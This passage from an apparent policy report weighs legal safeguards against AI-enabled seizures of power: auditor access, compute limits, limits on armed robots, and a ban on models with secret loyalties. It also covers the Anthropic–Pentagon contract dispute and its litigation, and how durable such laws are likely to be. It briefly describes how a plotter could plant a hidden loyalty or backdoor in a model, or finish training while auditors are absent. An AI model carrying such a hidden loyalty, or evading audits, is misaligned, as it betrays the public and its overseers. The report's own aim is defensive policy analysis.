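Davidson told AXRP that several measures that help with misaligned AI, including transparency, evaluations and whistleblower protection, also help against power seizure, and that together they help "a fair bit".

The main drawback of a package is that legislators may have to weaken every part to pass it. If bargaining halved every effect, the five would still remove about 6.5 points, more than auditors at full strength. If it cut every effect to a quarter, they would remove only 3.5, and Congress would have done better to pass one strong law. These figures may overstate the value of a weak package, because politicians might decide they had dealt with the problem.

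A smaller package would leave less to bargain over. Auditor access and compute limits together would remove about 8.1 points, more than two-thirds of what all five safeguards would remove. But they would stop only a fifth of the seizures by a president who sends armed robots to the Capitol. Adding the military safeguards would stop 60% of those and raise the total reduction to about 9.5 points.

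## Which safeguards can be adopted now and would be hard to remove

The scores for auditor access, compute limits and military safeguards hold only if Congress passes the strong version of each and nobody repeals it, neither of which is safe to assume. A weaker rule that lasts thirty years may prevent more power seizures than a strong one that the next president cancels.

### Why some rules last

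James Madison feared that written limits on government would be "parchment barriers" that whoever held real power could ignore. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why powerful people ever obey constitutional rules that constrain them. Courts don't fully explain this, because judges command no troops and depend on others choosing to obey them.

Part of his answer is that some rules create groups that would lose from repeal. Americans can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income, and homeowners and lenders make that deduction very hard to abolish. Similarly, tradable pollution permits give some companies profits that they will fight to keep, while a carbon tax does not. Reforms that help everyone a little tend to be less durable, because the movement that wins them can't stay mobilised for long and the narrower groups that dislike them can wait.

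Laws against power seizure help everyone a little, so drafters need to give somebody a strong reason to defend them. Officers who held the codes for armed robots would lose authority if Congress repealed the rule that gave them the codes. Repealing other safeguards would take business from auditing firms and take away the chips reserved for legislators' security office. A ban on secret loyalties has no comparable defenders unless it also rewards whistleblowers or lets customers sue.

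Such groups take time to form, so a new rule is weakest in its first years. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalist Party passed a law creating new judgeships and filled them with its supporters. Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the law in 1802 and began impeaching Federalist judges. A safeguard that one party passes over the other's objections could likewise be repealed once the other party takes power.

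A safeguard also holds better if everyone can see when it is breached. A US president's term ends at noon on 20 January, so soldiers, officials and voters would all know at the same moment that he had stayed too long. They could act together without first arguing about whether he had broken the rule. But Levinson observes that politicians follow the constitutional text most closely when little depends on it, and find ways around it when a lot does.

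The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto in 1973, generally requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities after 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". The resolution set a precise deadline but did not precisely define "hostilities", the term that triggered it. A limit of 50 armed robots would likewise need a precise definition of an armed robot.

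Levinson suggests that offices and procedures tend to outlast particular policies because nobody can be sure whom they will help. A party that resents an auditor's report this year may want one when it is in opposition. This favours creating an auditing office over listing forbidden uses of AI. However, the reasoning only applies to people who expect to lose power some day, so it would not persuade a president who plans never to leave. In a reply to Levinson, Chafetz adds that people keep constitutional commitments partly because they feel morally bound to. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, fewer people in those roles will feel that obligation.

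National constitutions have lasted an average of 17 years since 1789, according to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007), which treats an ambitious executive as a principal threat to them. The paper finds that constitutions last longer if many groups took part in adopting them, if the text is specific, and if amendment is fairly easy. *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, from the Comparative Constitutions Project, explains that easy amendment helps because people replace a constitution they cannot adjust. The American Constitution is an exception, since it is both very old and very hard to amend, and these findings may not apply to single laws. Still, a constitution may be the wrong place for detailed rules about a technology that changes every few months.

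### Rules that a determined leader could cancel

Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to power. They think the safeguards would still help because many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if it were easy. A chief executive who has never planned a coup might be tempted if he could make the company's next model loyal to himself with one instruction. He would probably not try if he first had to switch off the logging, dismiss the head of security and explain both to the board.

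Trying to remove a safeguard can also warn other people. A president who asks Congress to drop the limit on armed robots reveals something about his plans before he controls the robots. Removing some safeguards would also deprive other powerful people of things such as information or a say in decisions, and Davidson and colleagues expect those people to resist.

The argument is most convincing for executives and generals, who would have to do something conspicuous. It is weaker for a president who removes checks over several years, because he can give a separate excuse for each one, such as saving money.

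A government has more trouble cancelling a contract by itself, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much protection that gives.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and for a long time the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security risk. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

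In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

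Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

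Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

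Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief that it sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misapplied the statute. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

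The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war (summarised in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

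On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by late November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, one designation is unlawful and the other remains in force.

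### What the contract protected

Davidson and colleagues were right that the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could buy from someone else, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One supplier's terms restrain a customer only if the other suppliers insist on the same terms or have a much worse product. Even Lin's ruling, which protected Anthropic from punishment, left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, so it did not protect the public from the uses that Anthropic had banned.

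The two bans were also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Davidson and colleagues had more confidence in terms that a supplier enforces technically, and the dispute did not test those. But if Anthropic could have switched Claude off during an operation, the Pentagon would have had a much better reason to call the company a risk.

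The dispute did not test a statute either, and the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, not help with a coup. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that commanders face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A democratic version of this argument is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Both arguments are good reasons for Congress, rather than a company, to set the limits.

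The docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade groups. By Levinson's reasoning, suppliers who fear they could be punished next make useful allies. But people can oppose the punishment without supporting the two bans, and the briefs did not persuade the panel.

The government's most persuasive point was that nobody could be sure what was inside the model. Michael warned in his memo of "hidden biases or backdoors", which nearly describes a secret loyalty, so the administration has already put in writing the fear that a ban on secret loyalties would address. Independent auditors with full access to models could also give the Pentagon a better basis for trust than its opinion of a company's chief executive.

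### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda and that there will be hearings and subpoenas. Much of the campaigning on AI was about jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots, so safeguards against a power seizure will have to compete with those issues for Congress's time. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature.

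Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a presidential veto. Its only override in Trump's first term came in January 2021, on the annual defence act, and succeeded because members of both parties wanted the rest of the bill. Safeguards therefore have better prospects inside a bill that Congress has to pass every year than on their own.

Another way to avoid a veto is to delay when the law takes effect. President Carter signed the Presidential Records Act in 1978, but it covered only records made from 20 January 1981, when the next presidential term began. Congress could likewise pass limits on a president's use of AI that take effect in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Neither party knows who will hold the office then, so each has a reason to want the limits. However, the delay would leave two years without protection.

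Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and it would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait would help against secret loyalties, because auditors could examine a model before it could pass a loyalty on. The power to block training is more worrying, because a president who controlled it could use it to threaten developers. The plan also regulates developers, so it would not restrain a president's use of AI he already has.

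According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich developer can more easily pay for evaluators and wait 90 days than a new rival can. But Levinson's work suggests that a law without self-interested supporters may not last. Congress should look for supporters who gain when the law is enforced, such as auditors and whistleblowers, rather than rely on the companies being inspected.

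Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Against a power seizure, resilience could mean paper ballots, well-staffed courts and an army that can still fight without AI. States and counties can do some of this without the president's approval, and because thousands of local offices run American elections, no single decision could undo it all. Kapoor et al. expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. If that is wrong and governments automate quickly, resilience that depends on human officials could disappear when the country needs it.

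### The highest rung each safeguard could reach in 2027

No safeguard is likely to gather enough support in 2027 for a constitutional amendment or a treaty, so a statute is the strongest realistic option. How hard the statute would be to remove depends largely on what kind of statute it is and who has a reason to defend it.

| Safeguard | Highest rung in 2027 | Who would defend it | Who could cancel or weaken it |
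|---|---|---|---|
| Military command | Statute, as part of the annual defence act | Officers who share control of the machines; the armed services committees | A later Congress; a court, if it finds that the rule intrudes on the commander-in-chief |
| Elections | Statute, starting with a condition in yearly spending acts | Whichever party is out of power; state attorneys general | A Congress that does not renew the condition; officials who pass the work to a friendly company |
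| Ban on secret loyalties | Federal criminal statute, with matching state laws | Customers, including the Pentagon; rival developers; whistleblowers who share in fines | A later Congress; a president who pardons offenders or appoints lenient prosecutors |
| Auditor access | Statute, with private agreements until then | Auditing firms; legislators in the minority | Congress, by cutting the budget; the president, if he appoints the auditors |
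| Compute limits | Statute for reporting and reserved chips, but probably not for a cap | Legislators and auditors who use the chips; cloud companies that the government pays for them | Congress, by ending the money; large developers, by lobbying |

The ban on secret loyalties may be the easiest to pass. Few companies would want to defend a right to hide whom their models serve, and the administration has already complained about hidden back doors. States could pass it too, though a federal law might override their laws. The ban's weakness is that a president can appoint prosecutors who never enforce it.

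The rule on government AI has a precedent in spending law. Nearly every year since 1951, Congress has barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that the Education Department had violated this ban by secretly paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote the president's education law. The office could publish its finding but not punish anyone. Congress could extend the ban to AI in a sentence or two, and a president could not veto it without also vetoing his own departments' funding.

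A limit on the number of armed robots inside the country could also pass through a defence act. It has better prospects than the requirement for a judge's signature, which could be challenged as unconstitutional. The law should state that if a court strikes down the judge's role, the limit and the other signature requirements remain in force.

How much protection auditors can offer depends on who appoints them. A president might sign a bill that puts them in the Commerce Department, as Warner's would, but refuse one that makes them answer to Congress. Auditors in the Commerce Department would offer little protection against the president. Congress could get around this by first funding its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office, which can already examine what agencies buy, and later giving them a right to enter developers' offices.

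A cap on any one company's share of compute is the least likely safeguard to be adopted and to last. Its benefits would be spread across the whole country, while the burden would fall on a few very rich companies, which would have strong reason to keep lobbying against it after the public lost interest. Reserved chips have a better chance because cloud companies would earn money from them.

### The cost of a mistaken rule

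A safeguard that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. Congress can address this by setting an expiry date, or by requiring a review while the safeguard stays in force. An expiry date is riskier because it lets opponents end the safeguard by doing nothing. If Congress had to renew a safeguard every two years and had a 90% chance of doing so each time, the safeguard would have a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. Someone plotting to seize power could also plan around the expiry date.

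Expiry dates make it easier to drop a safeguard that lawmakers come to regret. After Watergate, Congress let a panel of judges appoint independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. By 1999, long investigations of the Reagan and Clinton administrations had turned both parties against the law, and they let it expire. If it had been a constitutional amendment, it might still be in force. But its expiry also removed a check on presidents without anyone having to vote for repeal.

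In a review, an independent body reports on how the rule is working and Congress votes on changes, but the rule stays in force unless Congress passes a new law. Congress can make the principle permanent and leave the details open to review.

| Safeguard | Harm if Congress drafts it badly | What should be permanent | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military command | A slow response to an attack on American soil | Approval by someone the president cannot quickly replace | The number of machines, and the exception for an invasion |
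| Elections | Agencies' chatbots refuse ordinary questions about policy | The ban on partisan use, and the logs | Which systems it covers |
| Ban on secret loyalties | Developers avoid harmless customisation | The prohibition | Penalties, and the form of disclosure |
| Auditor access | Leaked secrets, stolen models, or false reassurance | The right to inspect | Which records and tests auditors use |
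| Compute limits | Slower research, or a limit in units that no longer mean much | Reporting and some reserved capacity | The size of the reserve, and any cap |

Mistakes in military rules would do the most harm, even if the rules apply only at home. Davidson and colleagues advise judging machines by what they could quickly become, not by what their owners built them for, because a general-purpose robot can pick up a gun. That closes a loophole, but a warehouse full of delivery robots could then count as an army. The limit on the number of robots and the definition of which ones count will both need regular correction, which Congress can make each year in the annual defence act. The president should not be able to change either on his own, because he could then raise the limit from 50 robots to 5,000 on the morning of a coup.

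Mistakes in the elections rule would do little harm, so an annual spending condition is a reasonable place to start. However, the government's financial year ends on 30 September, about five weeks before a November election, so the condition could lapse just before a vote. Stopgap spending bills usually carry existing conditions forward, but a permanent statute would remove that risk.

The ban and the auditors' right of access should not expire. Someone can insert a secret loyalty into a model years before it matters, so even a short gap could do lasting damage. A plotter could wait for the auditors to leave and finish training the model before they returned.

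A cap on companies' chips is the one safeguard here that should expire unless Congress renews it. Nobody knows how many chips a dangerous project will need in five years, or whether the largest American developer will still be ahead of China. If the cap expired, a company would still need time to build up a dominant share of the world's chips. As long as the reporting rules stayed in force, Congress would see this happening and could pass a new cap.
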